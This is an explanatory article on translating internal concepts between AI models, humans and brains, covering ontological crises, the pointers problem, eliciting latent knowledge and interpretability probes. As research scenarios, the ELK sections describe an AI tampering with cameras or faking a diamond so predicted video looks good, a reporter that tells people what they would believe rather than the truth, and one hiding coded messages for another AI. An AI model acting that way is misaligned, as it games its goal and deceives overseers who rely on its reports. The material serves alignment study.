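# Translating between the internal concepts of humans, AI models and brains

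## What does it mean to translate one system's concepts into another's?

A person, an AI model and a brain can each keep track of the same situation in different internal terms. Translating between them means finding a function that takes the values one system uses for a situation and returns the values another would use. The subject belongs mainly to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, but it also draws on statistics, the theory of causation and neuroscience, and has a root in philosophy. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) connect it to W. V. Quine, who popularised the point that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and still have radically different internal structures.

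The need to translate between concepts comes up in at least five settings. First, when an agent replaces the concepts in which its goal is stated, the goal has to be restated in the new ones. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) approaches this by constructing a function from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. Second, an AI model may hold information that its users cannot see for themselves, such as whether someone has tampered with a security camera, the scenario in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). An honest report of that information requires a map from the model's terms to the users'. Third, reading a model's internal numbers directly, the aim of Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), requires a map from numbers to words. Fourth, comparing two models requires a map that distinguishes a new concept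 from an old one stored differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists confusing the two among the sources of false findings. Fifth, comparing models with brains requires a map between two sets of activity patterns. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) points out that neuroscientists spent decades developing tools for such patterns before machine learning researchers adopted them.

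### Observables, latent variables and frames

An observable is a quantity that both systems can see or predict, such as the picture from a camera. A latent variable is an internal variable that a system uses to explain observables but that nobody observes directly. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* illustrates the difference with two agents, Alice and Bob, who predict the same list of numbers about equally well. In Alice's model the numbers come from repeated rolls of one biased die, so her latent variable is the bias. Bob's model is a large neural network with nothing in it labelled "bias". If they bet on the next number, they would offer roughly the same odds, so nobody could tell from their bets how differently they model the numbers.

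A system's representational frame is the whole set of latent variables it uses to represent the world. Alignment researchers usually call this an ontology, and they use the term "ontology identification" for the search for the parts of a learned model that correspond to given human concepts. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report on latent knowledge, described mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

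*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) formally defines the frame of a human judge. The frame consists of a finite set Ω of properties that matter to the verdict and a function λ, called the ontology. For each possible course of events ξ, λ(ξ) is a list of numbers recording how far each property in Ω is present. A translation map is a function from values in one frame to values in another. The paper concentrates on linear maps, in which each value in the second frame is a weighted sum of values in the first.

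For a neural network, researchers have to look for the frame in its activations. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation and written here as a vector h with d entries. A representation is a pattern of these values that encodes something about the input or the world. One entry often responds to several things that a person would consider unrelated, so single entries are poor candidates for concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in activation space that they interpret as each standing for one concept. Some of these concepts may have no human counterpart. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, whether or not people have a word for it.

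### A vault with two facts

A translation map can match a whole frame to another whole frame, or one concept to one concept. A whole-frame map can exist even when no concept-by-concept map does. Two yes-or-no facts about a vault are enough to show this.

Let x be 1 if someone has tampered with the camera, and let y be 1 if the diamond is present. Tampering inverts the picture, so a tampered camera shows a diamond when the vault is empty and an empty vault when the diamond is there. Let z be 1 if the picture shows a diamond. Then z = x XOR y, where XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. System A stores (x, y), and System B stores (x, z).

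| Situation | x (tampered) | y (diamond present) | z (picture shows diamond) | A stores (x, y) | B stores (x, z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest camera, empty vault | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Honest camera, diamond present | 0 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Tampered camera, empty vault | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Tampered camera, diamond present | 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

Both systems predict the picture without error. A computes it from x and y, and B stores it. The map from A to B sends (x, y) to (x, z), where z = x XOR y. The same operation recovers y from B, since y = x XOR z, so B holds all the information that A holds.

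Yet no single variable of B is y. The picture shows a diamond both in the second row, where the diamond is present, and in the third, where it is gone. If the four situations are equally common, knowing only z or only x leaves a 50% chance that the diamond is present. The mismatch between z and y is harder to notice when tampering is rare. If someone tampers on one day in a hundred, independently of where the diamond is, a guard who treats z as y will be right 99% of the time but wrong on every day of tampering.

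Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, study how a recoding of this form affects interventions. Suppose an experimenter wants to remove the diamond in the model and leave the camera as it is. In A, this means writing 0 into y. In B, no fixed value works in every state because z has to equal x, so the experimenter has to copy x into z.

The map between A and B is what *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) calls a bijective translation, which keeps every detail of the original model. A constructive causal abstraction also requires each high-level concept to have its own group of low-level variables, which overlaps with no other group and determines the concept's value by itself. A group may contain many variables, so y can depend on two of them. B fails the requirement because one of those two is x, which the concept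 of tampering already needs. A is not privileged either, since someone who started from B's frame would find that A has no variable for the picture.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read one labelled concept from another model's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear version, which is still the most common. The researcher collects activations, labels each one according to whether the concept applies, and fits

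p = g(Wh + b)

where p is the prediction, W and b are weights and an offset learned from the labelled examples, and g turns the resulting score into, say, a probability. Because the score is a weighted sum, a linear probe can find a concept only if the concept lies along some direction in the space of activations.

A linear probe can read x or z from B, but not y, because no weighted sum of x and z with a cut-off gets more than three of the four rows right. A more flexible probe gets all four right, but then it is unclear whether B has the concept or the probe computes it. Barez and colleagues make the same distinction between a property that can be computed from a representation and one that the representation encodes.

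A trained network has produced a case very like the vault. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Nanda and colleagues probed a model trained on records of Othello, a board game with black and white stones. Linear probes for black against white were right only 62 to 75% of the time. Probes for "mine" against "yours", relative to the player about to move, reached 99% in a middle layer. A stone's colour is again an exclusive-or, this time of whose stone it is and whose turn it is. If the researchers had probed only for colour, they could easily have concluded that the model kept no simple record of the board.

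High probe accuracy shows that the information can be recovered from the activations, but not that the model uses it. The probe may be detecting something correlated with the concept, or later layers may ignore the information. One safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. A stronger test is a causal intervention, in which the researcher changes the internal value and checks whether the output changes as the proposed translation predicts.

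A probe also requires someone to name the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder does without labels. It is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. An encoder turns h into a longer list c, most of whose entries are zero. A decoder gives each entry of c its own direction and adds them up, so that the rebuilt activation is ĥ = b + Dc, where the columns of D are the directions. Training minimises

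‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖c‖₁

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries of c, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between them. The dictionary has more features than h has entries because many researchers suspect that models pack more concepts into their activations than those activations have dimensions (the superposition hypothesis). Finally, a person or another model looks at the inputs on which a feature is most active and proposes a description of it.

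*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, stresses that this objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity rather than recovery of the right structure. For example, suppose B writes x and z along two perpendicular directions of length one, and the dictionary's directions must also have length one, as they usually do. A dictionary with one feature for x and one for z rebuilds every activation perfectly. So does a dictionary with three features, one for each of the states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Neither has a feature for y. The penalty on c is the same for both dictionaries except in state (1, 1), where it is 2 for the first and √2, about 1.41, for the second. Training therefore favours the three-feature dictionary, which has a feature for "tampered camera showing a diamond", over the one that matches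 the two variables B actually stores.

Synthetic data, where the experimenter knows the true features, support the worry. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test with 128 true features, run on a sparse autoencoder that keeps a fixed number of entries active for each input. The autoencoder recovered 98.4% of the true features when that number was 20 and 23.4% when it was 50.

### Existence, uniqueness and verification

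Any proposed translation faces three questions: does a map exist, is it unique, and can anyone check it?

In the vault example, a map exists between the two frames, but no map exists from any single variable of B to y. If B stored only z, the map between the frames would not exist either, because B would be in the same state in the second and third rows. Wentworth and Lorell prove more generally when one system's latent variable must be a function of another's, and they call the variables that qualify natural latents.

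Whether a translation is unique depends on the evidence. If a guard labels examples of "diamond present" and "diamond absent" only on days when nobody has touched the camera, the labels cover just the first two rows of the table. There are sixteen ways to assign a yes or a no to B's four states, and four of them agree with every label. One is the correct rule, x XOR z. Another is z alone, which matches what the picture shows. More labels from such days can't distinguish these two rules, because they differ only when someone has tampered with the camera. The correct rule is therefore not identifiable from these labels. A latent variable is identifiable when the evidence determines it up to some stated class of changes, such as relabelling.

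Labels from days of tampering would answer the question, but a guard who sees only the picture cannot supply them. Lang and Forré account for this gap in their formalism by distinguishing the properties events have from those a person believes they have after an observation. In their example, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but people judging it from video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Agreement with human judgement therefore tests a translation only where that judgement is sound.

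With activations there may be no sound judgement to start from, because nobody knows beforehand what a given activation encodes. Anthropic works around this by training one model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. It scores the description by how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. This constrains the description, but only loosely. In the vault example, the first model could report B's x correctly but write "empty" whenever the diamond was present and "diamond" whenever it was gone. The second model could still rebuild the activation perfectly if it had learned the same inverted code.

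## What happens to a goal when the concepts it was stated in are replaced?

In alignment theory, the oldest form of the translation problem concerns a single agent that changes its own model of the world. Suppose a programmer states the agent's goal as a utility function, a rule that assigns each state of the world a number by how desirable it is. The rule has to refer to states as the agent's model describes them. If the agent then adopts a better model with different states, the rule has nothing to apply to. *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a robot that collects loose change around a house. Its utility function takes as input a list of the everyday objects in its model. When a prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics, the utility function receives particles instead of coins, returns an error and crashes the robot.

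Peter de Blanc named this kind of problem an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. His example is an agent that must keep a region of space at a particular temperature. In classical physics, temperature depends on the movement of atoms, but a quantum model may not include atoms at all. Stating the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs would avoid the crisis, because those inputs stay the same when the model changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc rejects this solution because programmers care about what happens in the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

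### De Blanc's procedure

De Blanc works with finite state models. At each step the agent takes an action, and the model moves to a new hidden state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The new state determines the probability of each sensation. A model with n states therefore consists of an n × n transition matrix Tˣ for each action x, and a matrix A of the sensation probabilities in each state. The agent has an old model O₀ and a new model O₁, which share the same actions and sensations.

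The utility function U applies only to states of O₀. To extend it to O₁, de Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The map is stochastic, meaning that it gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state s is then an average over the old states r:

U₁(s) = Σᵣ φ(r | s) U(r)

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models and not on how anyone labels their states. He also wants it to be as close as possible to an isomorphism, a one-to-one matching that preserves every transition and sensation. For this he needs a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones. (De Blanc writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.)

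The test of a good pair of maps is whether each model can simulate the other. Start in a new state, translate it into the old model with φ, let the old model predict the result of action x, and translate the result back with ψ. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should predict similar sensations. De Blanc therefore chooses φ and ψ to minimise

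Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where D adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the columns. This divergence measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which makes the matrix sizes inconsistent, but his description in words matches the terms above.)

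De Blanc tried the method on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting values and kept the best result. The last column below shows the result of applying the same map to a different goal, standing in the second of the four old cells.

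| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility, goal "right end" | Utility, goal "old cell 2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent's goal is still to stand at the right end, as intuition suggests it should be. This is an easy case, though, because the agent can detect when it is there. With the other goal, the middle cell gets about half the value of cell 2, and it is hard to say whether that is right.

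De Blanc remarks that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. The old states do come back correctly at least 85% of the time, but the middle cell of the new corridor comes back as itself only 28% of the time and as one of its neighbours the other 72%. Four states can't represent five distinctly, so a goal carried over in this way can't make full use of the distinctions that the better model adds.

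De Blanc presents the method as a starting point, calling it ad hoc and saying it would be computationally intractable for large models. The method does not cover continuous models, time steps of different lengths, or agents whose sensors or motors change.

### Diamonds in a universe without basic atoms

In *Diamond maximizer* (2015), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky posed a harder version of the problem by asking for a formula for an agent that would create as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. He chose diamond because it seems to have a precise definition: carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. *Ontology identification problem*, on Arbital, a website Yudkowsky started, argues that even this goal is hard to specify because the programmers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of or how the agent's model represents them.

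AIXI illustrates the difficulty with representation. It considers every computer program that could generate its sensory input. The program that best predicts its webcam images might model the world in atomic detail. But the programmers would not know the model's format, so they could not write a rule to count the diamonds in it. If they rewarded pictures of diamonds instead, the agent could arrange for the webcam to show them.

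The programmers might therefore restrict the agent to hypotheses in a format they understand. Arbital describes AIXI-atomic, a variant that considers only universes made of classical atoms. Its utility function can count carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours in any future it considers. But real atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics. A sensible agent would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons plus its electrons, and would carry on making diamonds. AIXI-atomic can't do this because none of its hypotheses treats nuclei as basic. Its simplest explanation is that a giant computer, made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling its webcam. It would then try to maximise diamond in the universe outside the simulation.

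This failure is worse than the robot's crash. The goal still has a definite meaning, but it is the wrong one. The agent's predictions about its webcam may be excellent, so nobody could detect the error from them.

Arbital calls the missing step utility rebinding and states that no candidate formula for it exists, but de Blanc's procedure is a candidate for small finite models. It offers little help with arbitrary computer programs. The problem can arise without a revolution in physics. A realistic agent would use several levels of description, such as wings in aerodynamics and atoms in chemistry, and would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered what underlies quantum fields.

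### The pointers problem

In these examples the programmers understand the agent's first model and write the goal in it. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) instead starts with two minds, a human whose values matter and an AI with its own model. Wentworth represents the human as an ideal reasoner who has a causal model of the world and chooses actions to maximise expected utility. Nearly everything such a person cares about is a latent variable. For example, people value other people's happiness rather than the pattern of light that reaches their eyes.

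People also care about the true values of these variables, not just their own estimates. Someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. But the variables belong to the human's model, which may be wrong. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. There are no ghosts to make happy, and persuading this person that the ghosts are happy would not satisfy the value.

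The pointers problem is to specify which functions of which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in the human's model, and what "correspond" means. An AI that uses the human's model may make bad predictions. If it uses a better model, that model may not contain the inputs to the human's utility function.

Human feedback doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world low when the pictures show mass graves, but does not notice a genocide that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that people want mass killings kept out of the news. Asking the person to rank the AI's actions instead requires the person to predict their effects. Some actions may not fit the person's model of the world, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted a premodern thinker's. An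 AI also can't learn everything people value from their behaviour, because their choices don't show how much they value the happiness of strangers whom those choices never affect.

### Choosing the best structural match

De Blanc would respond by finding the closest match between the two models and carrying the values across. He assumes that the models resemble each other because they describe the same reality. Even when they do, their structure may not determine which states correspond. Suppose both models have two states, one with a diamond in a box and one with a glass copy, and no action or sensation distinguishes them. Let φ and ψ both swap the two states. The two swaps cancel, as with the inverted descriptions of the vault, so every prediction about transitions is correct, and the sensations are the same in both states. The swapped match therefore gets the same perfect score of zero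 as the correct one, but it assigns all the value to the glass. A scratch test would distinguish the two matches, but Wentworth's examples include facts that a person can never check.

The procedure also cannot indicate that a concept has no counterpart. Each new state must map to some distribution over old states, so the procedure would still assign a score for the happiness of ghosts in a world without ghosts. A large remaining mismatch might serve as a warning, but de Blanc does not say how large it must be before the agent should reject the map. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that a missing counterpart is one of several problems that need different methods. Replacing atoms with subatomic particles changes the level of detail, whereas an agent that must locate someone's sister loses the object of its goal when it learns that there is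 no sister.

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* defends a default rule for concepts that do have a counterpart: if X turns out to consist of Y, an agent should value Y as it valued X. Someone who values warmth should go on valuing it after learning that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The rule is harder to apply if the person has always valued the "heat" of chili peppers and of fireplaces as one thing, since these are physically different. The article also concedes that consistency can't justify the rule, because an agent that stops caring about warmth altogether is as consistent as one that values the moving particles. Its argument instead appeals to which kind of agent people who have not yet settled the question would rather become.

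Finding the best match for an old concept may involve a value judgement. A diamond maximiser that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but is heavier, counts as carbon. Arbital compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person in the morally relevant sense. Someone could know every relevant fact about a chimpanzee's brain and still be unsure.

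*Ontological Crisis in Humans* is more pessimistic. It suggests that evolution may have made human concepts such a hodgepodge that no sufficiently principled translation exists. People mostly avoid the issue by keeping their everyday concepts and consulting physics only when it improves a prediction, so they never have to decide which patterns of particles constitute pain. According to the essay, this is unlikely to work in a future with vast numbers of copied minds or group minds without clear boundaries.

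### Learning the concept again from data

Another reply is that nobody should write the definition of a diamond by hand. A commenter on the Arbital page argues that an agent that can learn what "programmer" means in one physical theory can relearn it in the next by the same method, or that its beliefs about the word will adjust on their own. The commenter considers the diamond example misleading because it encourages people to specify a model of the world and define diamond within it, which the commenter thinks is a dead end anyway.

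This objection works against AIXI-atomic. An agent that learned about diamonds from samples would have no reason to insist on fundamental atoms. But the objection assumes that the samples, together with the way the agent generalises, pick out the intended concept. An agent could classify every sample of ordinary diamond correctly whether its rule included or excluded carbon-14. A discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises the same difficulty for values. If an agent could learn a value-laden concept from a narrow set of answers to objective questions, where would the information about values have come from? One participant answers that it comes from the assumption that a true boundary exists. If so, much depends on the assumptions the designers build into the learner.

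Arbital suggests identifying diamonds as the causes of labelled pictures of diamonds, or searching the agent's model for something with the right structure, such as units that each bond to four similar units. Either method could be rerun whenever the model changed. Both require a model in which a program can find causes and categories, and an arbitrary predictor might not contain either. *The Pointers Problem* is more hopeful about some everyday concepts. Trees, for example, form a repeated pattern that helps with prediction, so even an alien mind could notice it. Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents are meant to make this idea precise.

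An agent may learn a concept correctly and still not use it in its goal. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* warns against an AI that tracks only "quoted human concepts". Such an AI would be like a historian who knows exactly what medieval doctors meant by an excess of black bile but never tries to cure one.

### Keeping several translations open

If neither structure nor data determines the translation, the agent could keep several candidates and give each a probability. Let pᵢ be the probability of translation φᵢ. The agent would then choose the action a that maximises

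Σᵢ pᵢ E[U(φᵢ(s)) | a]

where the expectation is over the states s that might follow. This can go badly wrong. Suppose the agent gives equal probability to a strict translation, which counts only carbon-12, and a broad one, which counts any carbon. It can make either one carbon-12 diamond or three carbon-14 diamonds. The second option has an expected value of 1.5 against 1 for the first, so the agent makes carbon-14 diamonds, and if the strict translation is right it has made nothing of value. If it could ask first, the expected value would be 2: one diamond if the answer is "strict" and three if it is "broad".

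Arbital therefore recommends that the agent ask its programmers about ambiguities instead of optimising for a mixture. Taylor and colleagues (2016) list a similar aim among their research topics, which is to train systems to detect and report cases that the training data leave highly underdetermined. This works only if the candidate translations differ in the cases that matter and at least one of them is adequate. More observations of the world may not help the agent choose between the translations, since they can all share one model and make the same predictions. The agent needs evidence about what people mean, and people may not have an answer, as with the chimpanzee. The agent also has to identify its programmers, and if its instructions define them in terms of carbon atoms while its new model contains only quantum fields, it faces the original translation problem again.

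A review posted beneath *The Pointers Problem* proposes a formal way to combine uncertainty about the world with a fixed goal. The proposal starts from a deliberately incomplete model that contains the concepts the human cares about and assigns rewards to its states. Each more detailed hypothesis the agent considers must come with an interpretation map, which matches the hypothesis's states to states of the incomplete model and respects that model's rules. A detailed state gets the reward of the state it maps to. Learning can then refine the human's model, so it need not start as a complete theory of the world.

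The drawback is that the agent can't consider any hypothesis that lacks such a map. If the starting model contains a false assumption, the agent, much like AIXI-atomic, will have to explain the real world in terms that do not fit it. The reviewer also leaves open what such an agent could be guaranteed to learn when no observation can distinguish between its hypotheses.

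## Can an AI be trained to report what it knows instead of what a person would believe?

People also need to translate in the other direction, from an AI's model into their own terms. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train an AI to report facts that it uses in its predictions but that human observers can't see. They call this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

### The SmartVault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work all the actuators, so an AI operates them. The core of the AI is a predictor, a neural network that takes the camera's recording so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, another model learns to imitate their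 judgements, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted videos this model rates highly.

Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the AI might choose them because the video would still look good. The predictor could accurately predict what the camera would show after the tampering only if its computation took the tampering into account. More cameras would help, but a sophisticated enough plan might fool all of them, and the owner would have to keep improving the cameras as the security system found new ways to get around them.

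Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The obvious way to train the reporter is only on scenes so simple that people are sure of the answer, in the hope that it will also answer honestly about scenes people can't follow.

### Two reporters with the same training loss

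To test this strategy, the report imagines that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable depends directly on its "parents", the variables whose arrows point to it. The probability of a complete set of values is a product:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = Πᵢ P(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ)

Inference means fixing the known values and computing the probabilities of the rest. In the two-bit vault, arrows run from x (tampering) and y (diamond present) to z (picture shows a diamond). If the diamond is there half the time and someone tampers on one day in a hundred, as before, a guard who sees a diamond in the picture should infer a 99% probability that the diamond is there.

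Real networks are messier than this, but the report argues that it would be odd for a training strategy to work on them and fail on such a tidy predictor.

Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to be a direct translator, which computes each variable in the human's net from variables in the predictor's. For example, the predictor might record what is at every point in space, while the human thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The translator would find the point that contains the diamond and check which description fits.

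Training might instead produce a human simulator, a reporter that takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and runs inference in the human's net. It gives the answer a person would reach after seeing the same things, so it fails exactly when that person would be fooled.

In System B, the direct translator reports x XOR z and the human simulator reports z (a guard who is 99% sure simply believes the picture). These are the two rules that labels from days without tampering could not distinguish:

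| B stores (x, z) | Truth (y) | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |

Let the loss be the average squared difference between answer and label. Both reporters have a loss of zero. Adding tampered days to the training data can favor the human simulator. If the guard labels those days by looking at the picture, the human simulator still has zero loss, but the direct translator's correct answers don't match the labels on any of those days, so its loss is 0.01.

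### Better training data

The report is structured as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for any conceivable case in which it fails. A case counts only if the reporter gives a plainly wrong answer to a question it understands and the predictor has the right answer. A solution must also require only a little more computation than training the predictor alone, because otherwise developers might use the unsafe system instead.

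The builder first proposes getting better labels from a trusted person, who could operate the vault, try to fool other observers, and then label what really happened. If the operator exploits one of a camera's hundred software flaws, an observer might not think of that flaw. But a reporter could simulate an observer who checks all hundred. That reporter would get these labels right and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

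AI assistants could extend human understanding by speeding up science. The breaker replies that training a network may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than any research people can follow. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold may take far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. The last proposal is for people to adopt whichever Bayes net predicts best. That net may contain no variable for "diamond" or "robber", which brings back the problem of ontology identification.

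### Penalties for dishonest reporters

The way the reporters compute their answers might distinguish them even if their behaviour in training doesn't. The builder therefore adds a penalty to the training loss that depends on how a reporter computes its answers. When both reporters answer every training question correctly, training favours the one with the lower penalty.

A penalty on complexity could favour a direct translator over a human simulator, because the simulator has to contain the person's entire Bayes net, while the translator only specifies how each human concept appears in the predictor. But the translator's complexity can grow with the predictor's net, while the simulator's stays the same. Counting the people in a room from the states of quantum fields might take a longer program than imitating a person. The two-bit vault has the same problem if a reporter can read only the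 stored pair. In System A, the direct translator copies y while the human simulator has to compute x XOR y, so the penalty favours honesty. In System B, the human simulator copies z while the direct translator has to compute the XOR, so the penalty favours dishonesty.

**Computation time** may favor a direct translator over a human simulator. The predictor has already done its own inference, so the translator can look up the results, while the simulator must run inference in the human's net to answer even one question. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, looking up an answer may also be slow, and the inference needed for the training questions may be fairly easy. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample more hopeful than the earlier ones, since a clever dataset might contain inference problems hard enough to make translation faster. The translator would still have to be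 able to solve them. An encrypted message, for example, could be too hard for both reporters.

**Dependence on downstream variables.** The predictor works out the video last, so a reporter that relies on it seems suspicious. The builder could penalise reporters for using variables that the predictor computes late. Suppose a robber hides a theft behind a fake screen that later rips. A direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but a human simulator has to wait to learn whether the rip will be visible. In other cases, what people will believe is settled before what is true. Suppose a robber first makes the camera show a safe diamond indefinitely, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the robber controls the camera, a human simulator can conclude that people will believe the diamond is safe. It can save time by answering "yes" before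 the predictor has worked out whether the theft takes place.

Training could penalise a reporter for working with many predictors. A direct translator depends on details of one predictor. For example, it might check whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, which would produce nonsense with a predictor where those variables meant something else. A human simulator needs only the actions and the videos, so it works with any predictor that represents these in the same way. The penalty is roughly the logarithm of the number of predictors with which a reporter gives plausible answers. A human simulator could evade it by memorising the intended predictor and giving nonsense answers when attached to any other. This adds little complexity if the intended predictor is easy to describe. Even an enormous predictor can be easy to describe, as when a few physical laws govern a vast number of atoms.

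People could compare a reporter's answers in two nearly identical situations, one with obvious tampering and one with hidden tampering. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case is probably simulating a person. A possible counterexample is a reporter that works out which set of stories would look consistent to the people checking. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a consistent set of false stories always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. They are less sure that a reporter could always find one with little computation, and they say their argument is far from conclusive.

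Each of these counterexamples shows that a penalty does not guarantee honesty. They are not predictions about real networks, and they leave open how often training would go wrong in practice.

### How different might the AI's concepts be?

Christiano and colleagues use changes in physics, such as the move from solid objects to atoms, to illustrate an ontology mismatch, but they don't consider this kind of mismatch very likely. An AI might also use higher-level concepts than people do, for example by predicting society from principles about how ideas spread, without referring to any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messy mismatch, in which the AI's variables are neither higher-level nor lower-level than human ones and a person might not recognise them as concepts at all. Parts of existing language models already look like this, though they may turn out to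 be familiar concepts that nobody has deciphered yet.

Solving ontology identification might not be enough to solve ELK, because the predictor could contain learned processes that pursue their own goals. The ELK report has only a rough plan for these, so it says ontology identification might be 50% of the remaining difficulty or 5%. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution to ELK exists that works in the worst case.

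### What the ELK prize produced

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited other people to play the builder by proposing solutions. According to *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Including 24 honourable mentions, the awards totalled $274,000. Most proposals explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and ARC found possible counterexamples to all the main families of proposals.

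One family of proposals rewards a reporter when its answers help a second AI with a task, such as reconstructing the predictor's activations. A human simulator, which reports what a person would believe, ignores most of those activations, so its answers should be less useful. But a dishonest reporter could still earn the reward by hiding a code for the second AI in its wording, or in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

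Another proposal requires answers to change smoothly as the world changes. In one example, a fake screen goes up faster in each of a series of robberies, until it goes up between two camera frames. The direct translator gives almost the same answer about the last two attempts, while the human simulator abruptly switches from "stolen" to "safe". However, it is hard to define a small change in the world. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting the word "not" greatly changes their meaning with very little change in the activations.

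A third approach uses causal interventions. The trainer makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that flips one of the reporter's answers, reruns the later computation, and checks whether the other answers remain plausible. A reporter that simulates a human could still pass this test by treating some unimportant part of the state as a signal. If someone changed that part, the reporter would read the change as a coded description of the imagined situation and simulate a human answering questions about that situation instead. An intervention therefore tests a translation only if it changes the variables that carry the concept.

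### Looking for truth without labels

The first well-known experimental method avoids human labels altogether. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The researchers turned each question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and recorded the model's activations for both. They subtracted the average activation of each group, so that a probe could not simply detect the word "yes". Then they trained a linear probe to give the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimise the average of

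[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two statements' probabilities add up to one. The second term keeps the probe from meeting that condition by giving each statement a probability of one half. Across six models and ten question-answering datasets, the probe was on average four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

However, many things other than truth satisfy this formula. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, the loss is zero if p⁺ is 1 when the property holds and 0 otherwise, and p⁻ = 1 − p⁺. In the vault, z satisfies the formula as well as y does, because the guard's beliefs also obey the rule about negation. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proved a general version of this point, which is related to the argument that it is easy to find interpretations that make a system's states true. In practice,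 the probe tends to find whatever feature is most prominent. As *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains, the subtraction removes the difference between "yes" and "no", but the most prominent feature that remains need not be knowledge.

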